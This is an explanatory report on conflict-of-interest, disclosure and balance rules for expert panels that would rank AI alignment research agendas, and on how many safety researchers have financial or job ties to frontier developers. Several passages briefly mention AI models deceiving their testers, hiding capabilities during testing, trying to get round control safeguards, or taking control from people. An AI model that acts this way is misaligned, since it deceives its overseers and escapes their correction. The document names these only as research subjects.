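# Conflict-of-interest and membership rules for alignment panels when many experts work for frontier AI developers

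## What does an alignment priority panel do, and why does its membership matter?

Alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and not pursue harmful aims of their own. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Universities and non-profit laboratories do much of the rest, largely on grants from governments and charities. An alignment priority panel is a group of experts who advise those funders on where the money should go.

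The panel ranks research agendas, which are lines of alignment work that a funder could support. In interpretability, for example, researchers study a model's internal activity to find out how it arrives at its outputs. Evaluations test what a model can do and whether it will deceive the people testing it. Researchers in AI control design safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them. Alignment theorists look for mathematical accounts of when a trained system will behave as intended. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, a government body's guide for grant applicants, sorts such work under two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt, and how to build systems that do not attempt them.

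Researchers disagree about what alignment research is for. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, which leaves open whose intentions count. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, identify three ideals that the term covers: that a system reliably does the task it is given, that its use does not worsen social ills such as discrimination, and that a very capable future system does not take control from people. Work that serves one ideal can set back another. For example, someone worried about misinformation will welcome research that stops chatbots from making things up, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object that the same research makes a dangerous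 system more competent. How a panel ranks research agendas will therefore depend partly on which of these ideals its members hold.

### What it means to rank agendas

The sums at stake are substantial for a small field. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund, launched in 2025 with government, charitable and corporate backers, that awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. A priority panel works before this selection begins, advising a funder on which kinds of proposal to invite and which to favour when money is short.

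One way to produce a ranking is to ask experts for scores. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate the areas they knew from a list of 105 topics in AI reliability and security, a field that includes alignment. The experts scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance (whether solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and for tractability (whether about $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). The survey team then multiplied the two averages. Oversight of AI agents scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, for a combined score of 19.70 out of 25 and fourth place. Evaluations ranked well above machine-learning theory, though the two-year horizon in the tractability question put slow work at a disadvantage.

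Research on forecasting which new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first. Only three people rated its importance, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional for this sort of reason. With so few raters per topic, the choice of raters can determine the ranking.

### The decadal survey as a model

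The US National Academies, private non-profit bodies that advise the American government on science, use a more elaborate method called the decadal survey. About every ten years, researchers in a scientific field rank its goals and projects for government funders. Astronomers produced the first survey in 1964, and researchers in planetary science, Earth science and solar physics later adopted the practice. The seventh astronomy survey, Astro2020, is the clearest template for an alignment panel.

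The statement of task in the National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023) called for a committee of about 18 people with about nine panels under it. The National Academies appointed a steering committee of 20 and 13 panels with 127 members. Astronomers first submitted white papers, short documents arguing for a scientific question or a project. They sent 572 on science, then 294 on projects and the state of the profession. Six science panels each chose four important questions and one area ripe for discovery. Six programme panels then judged how well the proposed telescopes, missions and research programmes would answer those questions. The last panel covered the profession itself. An outside contractor, the Aerospace Corporation, estimated the cost and technical risk of many of the larger projects.

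The programme panels suggested projects, and the steering committee ranked them. The National Academies had sought "broad and open-minded thinkers" for the committee rather than advocates of particular missions. The committee also wrote decision rules, which tell agencies how to adjust the programme if budgets rise or fall. Independent reviewers then commented on the draft. Separating the specialists who assess projects from the committee that ranks them is probably the feature most worth copying for alignment, because the people who understand a research agenda best are usually working on it.

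These rankings can influence policy and funding. According to the National Academies' *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015), some federal agencies and Congress have adopted survey reports as definitive roadmaps. Steven Squyres, who chaired the 2011 planetary survey, recalls in the same report that when deep cuts threatened NASA's planetary budget around that time, scientists rallied behind the survey's recommendations and won back some of the money. That influence depends on researchers accepting the result even when their own projects rank low. The National Academies warn of "special interests" that bypass the committee and lobby politicians directly, and they regard a fair hearing for everyone at the start as the best protection. If an alignment panel's members appeared to be rewarding their own employers, disappointed researchers would have a good reason to bypass the panel.

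This was easier for astronomy because its sponsors were federal agencies and no one on the final 20-member steering committee listed a company as an employer. The closest case was Wanda Sigur, whom Fienberg's *Announcing the Astro2020 Steering Committee* listed as retired from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. An alignment panel with no company employees would leave out many of the people who have worked most closely with the newest models.

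### Conflict, bias and balance

People use "conflict of interest" loosely for at least three different problems, which have different remedies. The National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form* defines a financial conflict as a current financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably". Finding that someone has such a conflict is a judgment about their position and implies nothing about their character.

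AI research already has a well-documented example in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a ranked agenda for protecting AI systems and for restraining AI agents that turn against the systems hosting them. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to frontier developers and governments, and two of them own shares in it. Specifications for rigorous security testing ranked second among the most cost-effective priorities. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for detecting and correcting misaligned agents, and the paper's recommendations could widen that market as well. The authors disclosed all of these interests. RAND, the research institute where several of them work, sent the disclosure to reviewers with no financial stake and asked whether the method or the recommendations favoured the conflicted authors. The ranking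 came from more than 20 leaders and experts, so the commercial interests need not have affected it, although Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop.

Intellectual bias differs from a financial conflict of interest. A professor might have spent ten years on interpretability and argued in print that it deserves most of the available money, while holding no shares and taking no company funding. The result could affect her reputation and her students' prospects, but she has no financial interest of the kind just described. An earlier National Academies policy, quoted in Pielke's *NAS on COI* (2010), held that a conflict "means something more than individual bias". The present approach is to have members disclose their public positions and let them serve. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), written for boards that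 oversee the institution's work, gives a close parallel. An officer of a non-profit that has campaigned for deep-space missions should disclose this to fellow members when they consider a review of NASA's astrophysics agenda, and may then participate fully.

Balance is a property of the whole committee, so a committee can lack it even when no member has a conflict of interest. Of the 43 respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey who described themselves, about half were academics, one gave government as a main affiliation, and 84 per cent had their main expertise in machine learning or computer science. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the concentration of machine-learning academics may have favoured topics popular in that field and left views on privacy and fairness underrepresented. Checking each respondent for shareholdings would not have corrected this. Removing a member with a conflict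 of interest can even make a committee less balanced, if that person was the only one with first-hand knowledge of a subject.

### The dilemma over developers' staff

The argument for including developers' employees is that they know things outsiders don't. Companies produced 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, according to the AI Index, an annual statistical report cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and some of the relevant facts about companies' work are never made public. Casper and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to verify the result. A panel ranking research on such oversight would want to hear from someone who has seen it work or fail. Otherwise, it might give top priority to a method that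 has already failed on an unreleased model. However, confidentiality agreements may prevent employees from sharing the most useful information.

The opposing worry is that interested parties would be steering public or charitable money. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of specialists in AI safety and ethics, stresses the industry's access to deployment data and skilled researchers, but one interviewee, a policy manager at a non-profit, observed that companies have business incentives to make their models look extremely robust. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that the companies that evidence-based regulation might constrain also generate and control the data behind that evidence, and are a major source of funding for the research.

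A ranking could benefit a developer by directing grants to research the company would otherwise have to fund itself, or to work that spreads methods suited to its products. The company could also gain if research that was inconvenient for it ranked lower. O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible example, research on detecting abilities that a model hides during testing. A developer can have an incentive to understate what its model can do to meet regulatory standards, so companies may underinvest in that work, although Anthropic has done some of it. If an employee ranked the topic low, the rest of the panel would have trouble telling whether they were protecting the company or sincerely held a view formed in a workplace where the topic gets little attention.

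Alignment funding already involves money and people from AI developers. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic also backs it. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the advisory board at launch included Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. A priority panel would draw on the same small group of people, although advising a fund is quite different from voting on its priorities.

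### An illustrative panel

Suppose a government agency and a charitable foundation have about as much to spend as the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. They convene a panel of 18, about the size first planned for the Astro2020 committee, to rank six research agendas: interpretability, evaluations, AI control, alignment theory, scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise models on work too complex for people to check directly) and multi-agent safety (studying what goes wrong when many AI systems interact). Eighteen seats would allow three specialists per agenda only if the panel had no generalists, so in practice some members would have to cover two or more agendas.

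Suppose also that each member rates every agenda from 1 to 5 and the panel averages the ratings. If six of the 18 members each raise their rating of one agenda by a point, its average rises by a third of a point. That is more than the 0.29-point gap in O'Brien and colleagues' survey between the importance of overseeing AI agents (4.67) and detecting hidden capabilities (4.38). A third of the panel could therefore reverse the order of two similarly rated agendas. Decadal committees reach consensus through discussion, which makes each member's influence harder to calculate. A well-informed member may have far more than an eighteenth of the influence, or somewhat less if colleagues discount their views because of their employer.

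## What do the National Academies require of committee members?

When a US federal agency commissions a study from the National Academies, the law sets conditions on who may sit on the committee. These conditions are in section 1014 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*. Congress first enacted them in 1997 as section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the general law on outside committees that advise the government. A federal appeals court had just held that the general law covered the academies when they advised agencies, according to a letter of 17 April from the House Science Committee (2026) to the academies' president. Congress responded by exempting the academies and giving them a shorter list of duties.

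Under section 1014, the academy must make its "best efforts" to ensure that no member has a conflict of interest relevant to the committee's work, unless it promptly publishes the conflict and finds it unavoidable. It must make the same efforts to ensure that the membership is "fairly balanced", as the academy judges appropriate to the task, and that the final report is the result of the academy's independent judgment. Because the section requires only best efforts, an unbalanced committee probably would not violate it if the academy had searched seriously for other members.

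The academy has less discretion over procedure. It must publish the names and short biographies of the people it intends to appoint and let the public comment, before the appointments if practicable. With some exceptions for confidential matters, it must let the public attend meetings where outsiders give the committee information, and summarise closed meetings. After the report is published, it must name the main outside reviewers.

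An agency may not use a committee's advice if the academy broke these conditions or if any agency or federal official actually managed or controlled the committee. Section 1014 imposes no fine and gives rejected experts and members of the public no express right to sue.

### Where the law stops

The ban covers only committees that the academy creates "under an agreement with an agency" of the US government. The section would not apply if a charity or a foreign government hired the National Academies to rank alignment agendas, or if the UK AI Security Institute assembled its own panel. An American agency that set up its own panel would normally come under the general law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2016) explains that this law requires a membership fairly balanced "in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. The legal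 position of the illustrative panel of 18 therefore depends on which country's government is paying and who chooses the members.

The National Academies have often followed their own rules where the law did not require it. Their *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) covered nearly every committee that wrote reports for sponsors, whether or not the statute covered it. In 2025, when they paid for a climate study from their own endowments, they still published two members' conflicts. A charity or a foreign government could copy these rules into its contract with whoever runs an alignment panel, but it would have to add its own penalty, such as a promise to disregard a ranking from a panel that broke them.

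### What nominees must disclose

The National Academies' *Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* lists three policies: one for committees that write findings and recommendations, one for workshop planners and one for oversight boards. An alignment priority panel makes recommendations, so the first is the relevant one. Each nominee fills in a confidential form, last revised on 28 January 2025. Part A covers current financial conflicts of interest. The other parts cover past ties, opinions and anything else the public might reasonably want to know, and a nominee who discloses these can normally serve.

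The table shows how the form treats the most common answers. The first seven rows concern either an organisation whose finances the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect, or the nominee's own holdings if the work could affect them. "Disqualifies" means the nominee cannot serve unless the academies find the conflict unavoidable.

| Tie | If current | If it ended in the last five years |
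|---|---|---|
| Nominee's shares or other financial assets worth $15,000 or more | Disqualifies | No question |
| The same assets held by a spouse, partner or dependent child | Disqualifies | No question |
| Nominee's job, paid advice, directorship or work as an expert witness | Disqualifies | Published |
| Nominee's unpaid advice | Published | Published |
| Research support with restrictions, or awarded without regard to merit | Disqualifies | Published |
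| Merit-based research support without restrictions | Exempt | Exempt |
| Job or paid advice of a spouse, partner or dependent child | Published | Published |
| Nominee's public statements on a central issue | Published | Published |

The $15,000 floor applies to assets but not to income. Members must therefore report a $500 consulting fee from a company in Part A, but not $14,000 of its shares. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021), a watchdog group, pointed out that the floor applies to each holding separately. Someone with $14,000 in each of four AI companies would have $56,000 at stake and nothing to report in Part A. POGO wanted the academies to abolish the floor, but they kept it. They also kept an exemption for diversified mutual funds, which spread an investor's money so widely that one committee's report would hardly affect it.

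The rules on families are odder. A wife's shares in a company can disqualify her husband, but her job there cannot. The academies only publish the job, even though it may matter far more to the household's income. These questions don't cover adult children, who fall instead under Part D, a general question about anything that could affect public confidence in the committee. Its example is a member of a fuel efficiency committee whose adult daughter is vice president for engineering at a large car maker.

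### Research money from companies

For university researchers, the most important part of the form is probably the exemption for research support. It covers money that the funder awarded on merit and without restricting how the researcher does the work or publishes the results. A professor with a large grant from a frontier developer on those terms could omit it from her answers to Parts A and B. The form also does not specify whether a company's payment to a university or laboratory counts as support for the professor who works there. POGO asked the academies in 2021 to state that it does.

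POGO mainly objects that a researcher who depends on a company's money has a conflict even if the company attaches no conditions, because the researcher may want another grant. The 2003 policy addressed part of this problem. In studies meant for regulators, it treated a company's research funding as a conflict if the committee's findings could directly affect that funding, even if the researcher was free to publish. The present exemption has no such provision.

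The best argument for the exemption comes from a dispute about government grants. In *Independent Science Advice Under Siege*, Reed of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes *Cargill v. United States*, a 1999 ruling that a scientist with grants from the federal health department could still review research for it. The court reasoned that excluding everyone with links to the department would have removed many of the best-qualified reviewers. Reed adds that the grant money pays for equipment, staff and students and does not work like a salary. Both arguments partly apply to company grants. But a government department that funds health research rarely has a product to sell, and a frontier developer that chooses its own grant reviewers can more easily favour researchers it likes.

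### Opinions and affiliations

Nominees must list the publications and public statements from the last five years, including speeches, testimony and social media posts, in which they took a position on an issue central to the committee's work. They must also report ties from the same period to any organisation that has taken a public position on such an issue, even if the organisation has no money at stake. An alignment researcher who has advised a non-profit that campaigns for mandatory safety testing might have to report that tie.

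POGO asked the academies to go further by extending the five-year window for past relationships to ten years and treating those relationships as disqualifying, since a former consultant may hope for more work. It also urged them to reject nominees who cannot describe a relevant relationship because of confidentiality agreements. This last change would matter a good deal in AI, where former employees may be unable to say much about their work.

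### From nomination to final report

Suppose the academies are forming the 18-member alignment panel for an American agency, and a colleague suggests a professor who works on interpretability. She was a paid adviser to a frontier developer until two years ago and owns no shares in any AI company. Under the 2003 policy, anyone could suggest a name, including sponsors and interest groups, but only the academies chose the members.

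Because her consulting has ended, the professor lists it in Part B with its start and end dates. In Part C she lists the articles in which she argued that interpretability deserves more money. Academy staff review the form, and if they find no current conflict, the academies can appoint her provisionally. The academies post the proposed membership online and open a formal comment period of 20 calendar days, according to their public feedback page.

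How usefully the public can comment in those 20 days depends on what the academies post. In 2021 POGO complained that the announcements usually gave only cursory biographies and left out potential conflicts. According to the current form, the academies will publish nominees' relevant relationships and publications when they announce the committee. If they do, a reader can see the professor's consulting work alongside her articles, and might object that she is the fourth interpretability researcher on the list.

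The academies then weigh the comments and decide whether the committee has the expertise and balance it needs. They can confirm the professor, drop her or add someone with a different outlook. A new member triggers another 20-day comment period. In 2003, the chair of the National Research Council, the academies' operating arm, made the final decision. Committees at that time discussed their members' potential conflicts and biases at the first meeting and every year afterwards.

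The professor must also report any change promptly and in writing while she serves. If the developer offered her a job halfway through the study and she accepted, she would have a current tie covered by Part A. Under the 2003 policy, she would have had a current interest as soon as she applied for a particular job, even informally, but not merely because she might apply one day. Alignment researchers often move between universities and companies, so a panel that took a year or more over its ranking would probably face this situation at least once.

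### When the academies call a conflict unavoidable

Congress did not define "unavoidable". Under the 2003 policy, a conflict could be unavoidable if, for example, the person's knowledge was particularly valuable to the committee and the academies could not find anyone with comparable qualifications and no conflict. The academies' executive office and their lawyers had to agree that the conflict was unavoidable. The test has changed little since. The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) says the academies kept three members with ties to drug and biotechnology companies because they could find no other "available individual" with equivalent expertise and no conflict.

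In each of these published findings, the academies first state the expertise the committee must include, then name the member who has it, and then report that they could find no equivalent person without a conflict. How they define the expertise largely determines whether they can find such a person. If an alignment panel must include someone who has recently tested unreleased frontier models, most candidates will be developers' employees. But if it only needs someone who knows how to test language models, many academics will qualify and the exception will be hard to justify.

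The word "available" also lets the academies make an exception when an unconflicted expert exists but is too busy to serve. *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (National Academies, 2025) uses the same wording for two shareholders in energy and engine companies. Neither report's statement describes how many people the staff approached or how they searched. Outsiders can see who has a conflict and why the academies wanted that person, but they cannot check whether someone else could have filled the role.

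### Independence from sponsors

Separate rules limit sponsors' control over a study. Section 1014 bans actual control by federal agencies and officials. It does not mention control by companies or charities, although the academy must use its independent judgment in every report an agency commissions. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS Council Policy Statement on Objectivity, Independence, and Excellence* goes further and commits the academies to full autonomy from sponsors and donors.

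Under the 2003 policy, a sponsor's employees ordinarily could not join the committee, though they could act as liaisons. The academies allowed an exception for an employee who had unique scientific or technical expertise and no part in the sponsor's decisions about the study or its intended results, but only if they specifically found that the appointment would not compromise the committee's independence or appear to. Scientists at national laboratories often qualified, while senior officials generally did not. The House Science Committee objects that the current policy still lets people with close ties to a sponsor serve.

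If a frontier developer helped to pay for an alignment panel, as OpenAI helped to pay for the Alignment Project, its employees would have to satisfy the sponsor rule even if the company had no direct financial stake in the ranking. Under the 2003 conditions, a research engineer might pass, but the company's head of policy almost certainly would not. The National Academies also say they will avoid sponsors that others may see as advocates for particular policy outcomes, which could rule out some AI safety charities as well as some companies.

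### What changed after 2003

The 2003 policy defined a conflict more loosely than the present form does. It covered any financial or other interest that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. Under the policy, such an interest would ordinarily be financial, and the committee's work could directly affect it. The policy excluded past interests, and the academies kept confidential most of what members disclosed.

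According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the National Academies reviewed their rules after complaints about undisclosed industry ties behind two reports, one on pain relief and one on genetically modified organisms. Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* reports that in May 2017 they began printing members' conflicts in their reports, having previously posted them only online, and applied the same policies to their own staff. A new policy in September 2021 included the "directly and predictably" test and required disclosures covering the past five years. POGO thought the test one-sided because it covers how the committee's work could affect a member's interests but not how those interests could influence the work.

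The academies revised their policies again in January 2025. House Republicans have suggested that the revision relaxed the rules. They asked the academies to explain the differences but did not identify a looser clause. The 2025 form still has all the features POGO criticised in 2021, including the floor and the research exemption. Since 2003, the academies have made members' past ties far more visible but have not made them grounds for exclusion.

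The 2003 policy included a rule that seems especially relevant to alignment. If a committee helped to design a grant programme, its members had to disclose whether they or their employers wanted to apply for the money. The academies passed these disclosures on to the sponsor, which could then limit their right to apply. An alignment panel whose ranking feeds directly into a call for proposals would raise the same concern, for academics as much as for companies. The 2025 form has no specific question about plans to apply for such funding.

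### Balance without a quota

The statute, the form and the 2003 policy set no quotas, such as a maximum share of industry employees or a minimum number of academics. The House Science Committee (2026) quoted passages on balance from the current study-committee policy in a second letter, dated 21 April, and those passages contain no numbers either. Under them, the academies should consider whether the committee has an appropriate range of perspectives and whether its members can be objective. People with strong views may serve if they are "open to new learning". An alignment panel of 18 could therefore include 12 former employees of AI developers without breaching any numerical limit in these texts.

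Disputes about balance are hard to settle on this basis. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* objected to a provisional committee on the use of monkeys and other primates in research. Ten of the committee's 13 members had used animals in their own work. Three of its four questions concerned alternatives such as computer models and cell cultures, but only three members had expertise in these, and two of those three also used animals. These figures suggest a serious imbalance, but the academies could reply that judging the need for primates requires people who have worked with them.

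Critics cannot easily take such a complaint to court. Reed reports that several courts have found the general law's phrase "fairly balanced" unsuitable for judges to apply, which leaves agencies to interpret it. Challenging the academies would probably be harder, because Section 1014 omits the general law's reference to points of view, lets the academy decide what balance is appropriate, and requires only best efforts. The House Science Committee therefore has a point about weak outside enforcement, but it overstates the case in claiming that the section does not require public notice or open meetings. The academy must announce its open meetings and hold most data-gathering sessions in public.

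The academies argue that no formula could fit all their work. They run hundreds of committees at a time, and in their 2003 policy they argued that the variety among committees makes complete rules difficult to write. A study of an epidemic may need microbiologists and statisticians, and leaving out one discipline could ruin the study even if every member were distinguished. They also wrote that people from industry serve for their expertise and do not represent their industry. A fixed number of industry seats could encourage members to see themselves as delegates, which would make it harder for a panel to reach a shared ranking.

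That is a good argument for judgment, but it does not explain why the academies keep so much of their reasoning private. Comer (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee and a fierce critic of the academies' climate study, describes a candidate the academies rejected because her earlier work raised concerns about bias. They then chose her to review the committee's draft, while people who had made similar public statements served as authors. There may be a sound explanation, since reviewers comment on a report without deciding what goes in it. But the academies have withheld their staff's evaluations of members' potential conflicts as privileged, so outsiders cannot compare the decisions. An alignment panel could keep the same discretion and still publish a page or two explaining why it chose its mix of members.

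## How many alignment experts have ties to frontier developers?

Nobody has published a reliable count of alignment researchers by employer, and of the two most useful estimates of developers' safety staff, one is more than four times the other. Together they suggest that frontier developers employ roughly 15 to 40 per cent of the people who work full-time on technical AI safety, a field somewhat broader than alignment. The share with any tie to a developer must be higher, since it also includes shareholders, grant holders and former employees, but nobody seems to have measured it.

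### Researchers by employer

The low end of that range comes from an independent researcher's September 2025 tally of 68 active organisations that do technical safety research, with the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff. Roughly 90 of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, 130 in university groups and 50 in government, almost all at the UK AI Security Institute. The other 350 or so work at non-profits and smaller companies. The researcher searched for organisations with an AI research tool, then estimated each one's numbers from its staff pages, LinkedIn and its publications. A separate list of groups working on AI policy, forecasting and advocacy adds about 500 people, though most of them would not be obvious choices to rank technical research.

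Nearly all of these numbers are probably too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the tally. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. The tally also leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, and it lists one non-profit twice.

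The highest estimate, which Olson (2026) called rough, comes from her newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, compared with 15 in the September tally.

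Six months of hiring cannot explain most of that gap. Mentat points out that the estimate has no clear definition of safety work. A broad definition might include people who write usage policies or build filters for harmful requests, and few of them would be qualified to judge alignment theory. But 15 is almost certainly too low for OpenAI under any reasonable definition.

Replacing the September tally's figures for these companies with the 373 raises the developers' share from about 15 to about 41 per cent. But the tally may also have missed researchers outside the companies, and if it missed half of them, the share would be about 26 per cent. The illustrative panel of 18, if drawn at random from the field, would include three to seven developers' employees on average. A panel chosen for recent experience with the largest models would probably start with more.

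Co-authorship links many researchers to companies that don't employ them. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that produced today's chatbots. They used names and abbreviations in the authors' affiliations to distinguish companies from universities and non-profits. They found that 27.65 per cent of the papers had at least one author at a company, and in 2024 the figure was more than a third. Only 2.68 per cent of all the papers had only company authors. About nine in ten of the company-linked papers were therefore collaborations with researchers outside industry, so many academics have company co-authors without ever having worked for a company.

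That study covers all kinds of for-profit companies, most of which are not frontier developers. An author's affiliation also does not show whether they hold shares or receive grants. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the field's main professional association does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences, although journals usually do. Until conferences ask for these declarations, anyone counting ties other than employment will have to ask researchers individually.

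### Shares and options

Shares are now the largest financial tie by value, at least at Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its staff hold options to buy shares at a fixed price and restricted stock units, which are shares the company promises to deliver over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) cites the final prospectus, which lists about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion in stock units. At the offer price these were worth about $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

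The total doesn't subtract what staff must pay to exercise their options, but this makes little difference because the average exercise price is only $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The average per employee is more misleading, since people who joined early hold far more than recent recruits. Cameron cites outside estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, with up to 2,800 holding more than $10 million and about 600 holding more than $100 million. Former employees hold stock too, so an academic who left Anthropic two years ago may have more at stake than an engineer who joined last month.

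These sums far exceed the National Academies' $15,000 threshold for reporting assets, which 181 shares would pass at the offer price. One of the largest holdings belongs to Chris Olah, a co-founder who leads Anthropic's interpretability research. He has about 243 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. They were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. A panel's ranking of grants could hardly move the share price of a company that size, which makes it harder to say whether such a holding is a conflict.

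Experts who want to remove their tie to a developer by selling their shares might not be able to. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If the illustrative panel met this winter, a rule requiring members to sell their shares before joining would in practice exclude these employees.

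Anthropic's employees also have a small part in running the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock for staff other than the co-founders, which has no financial value but carries a vote on certain limited matters. Under the same document, a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company has the general power to elect most of the board. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule that trust. An employee who had sold every share would therefore still have some say in the company's direction.

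Staff at other developers have different financial interests. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, so the value of Alphabet shares depends less on the success of any one AI model than the value of Anthropic shares does. A nominee form with only a yes-or-no question about owning shares in a developer would not show this difference.

### Grants, model access and contracts

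University researchers are more likely to have ties through research funding. A developer may give a laboratory a grant, or pay a fellow's living costs for some months while its staff supervise the work. A fellowship can tie a junior researcher to the company by more than money, because the researcher may hope for a permanent job there.

Some of this money, such as OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, reaches researchers indirectly. The project's grant holders applied to a government institute, so a mathematician with one of these grants may never have dealt with OpenAI. Counting every grant holder as tied to the company would greatly increase the number of academics with ties, but would identify few people whom OpenAI could influence.

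Access to models can matter more than cash. A developer can waive the bill for a researcher who tests a commercial model thousands of times. It can also offer things it doesn't sell, such as an early version of a model or a view of the model's internal activity. Bosten and Kleinberg argue that the need for data and computing power makes universities dependent on companies and therefore vulnerable. Free access rarely appears in a researcher's accounts, and the researcher may not think of it as funding. But if the company withdrew that access, a doctoral student could lose the basis of a thesis.

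Evaluation contracts, such as Irregular's for security testing, create a more ordinary commercial relationship. The owner of such a firm depends on a few large customers and would benefit if funders or regulators asked for more testing. A headcount by employer would class Irregular's staff as independent. The September 2025 tally has the same problem, because some of the 350 people it counts at non-profits and smaller companies have employers that work closely with developers.

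### Past jobs and family links

Senior safety researchers change employers often. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a Chinese commentary on turmoil in the companies' safety teams, reports that Johannes Heidecke, who left OpenAI in July 2026, was the sixth senior safety leader to leave the company in two years. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on aligning systems smarter than people, went to Anthropic in 2024. Andrea Vallone, who had founded a research team on model policy, later went to Anthropic too. Miles Brundage left OpenAI's policy team for non-profit work on AI safety.

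Moves like these create ties that work in opposite directions. A researcher who goes from OpenAI to Anthropic has a current interest in Anthropic and may still own OpenAI shares. Someone who resigned in protest may be hostile to the former employer. 苗 recounts Leike's statement that OpenAI neglected safety and gave its resources to product teams. A panel that assumed former employees were loyal to their old companies would misjudge a person with that history.

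Family links are the hardest to count because almost nobody has to disclose them. Anthropic's filing contains one example, since US securities rules treat some of a spouse's holdings as the executive's own. Lichtenberg reports that the stake of Daniela Amodei, the company's president, includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her spouse. At the offer price, they would be worth about $22 million before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is her brother. No public record exists for less senior staff, but the field has perhaps one or two thousand full-time specialists, so couples and siblings at different organisations are probably not rare.

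### Charities with developers' money

Non-profits can look independent of developers while depending on their financial success. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offer price. The company is also putting 5 per cent of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg puts this at 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at $83 each. That is well over a thousand times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

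Nobody yet knows how much of this will go to alignment research. Pollard reports that charities in areas such as global health and animal welfare are preparing to compete for donations, and that it is unclear what the new donors will support. Even a very small share would make Anthropic's founders and staff some of the largest funders of alignment work outside the companies. A former Anthropic engineer could then be funding the salary of a non-profit researcher who had never dealt with Anthropic.

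The link may also last after the donor has given the shares away. Dario Amodei has placed about 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. He no longer owns the shares but still votes with them, according to Lichtenberg. A fund that keeps its Anthropic shares will also have less to spend if their price falls. In the illustrative case, one of the panel's two sponsors is a charitable foundation, so the panel's organisers would need to ask where the foundation's money came from as well as where the members work.

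### What developers publish

Developers' staff know some parts of alignment better than others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers included a paper if it appeared on one of the companies' websites or if its first author listed one of them as an affiliation. They then used its title and abstract to put it in the single category that fitted best. The table matches these categories as closely as possible to the illustrative panel's six agendas.

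| Agenda | Closest category in the review | Papers | Share of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Evaluations | Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Alignment theory | Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| AI control | Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |
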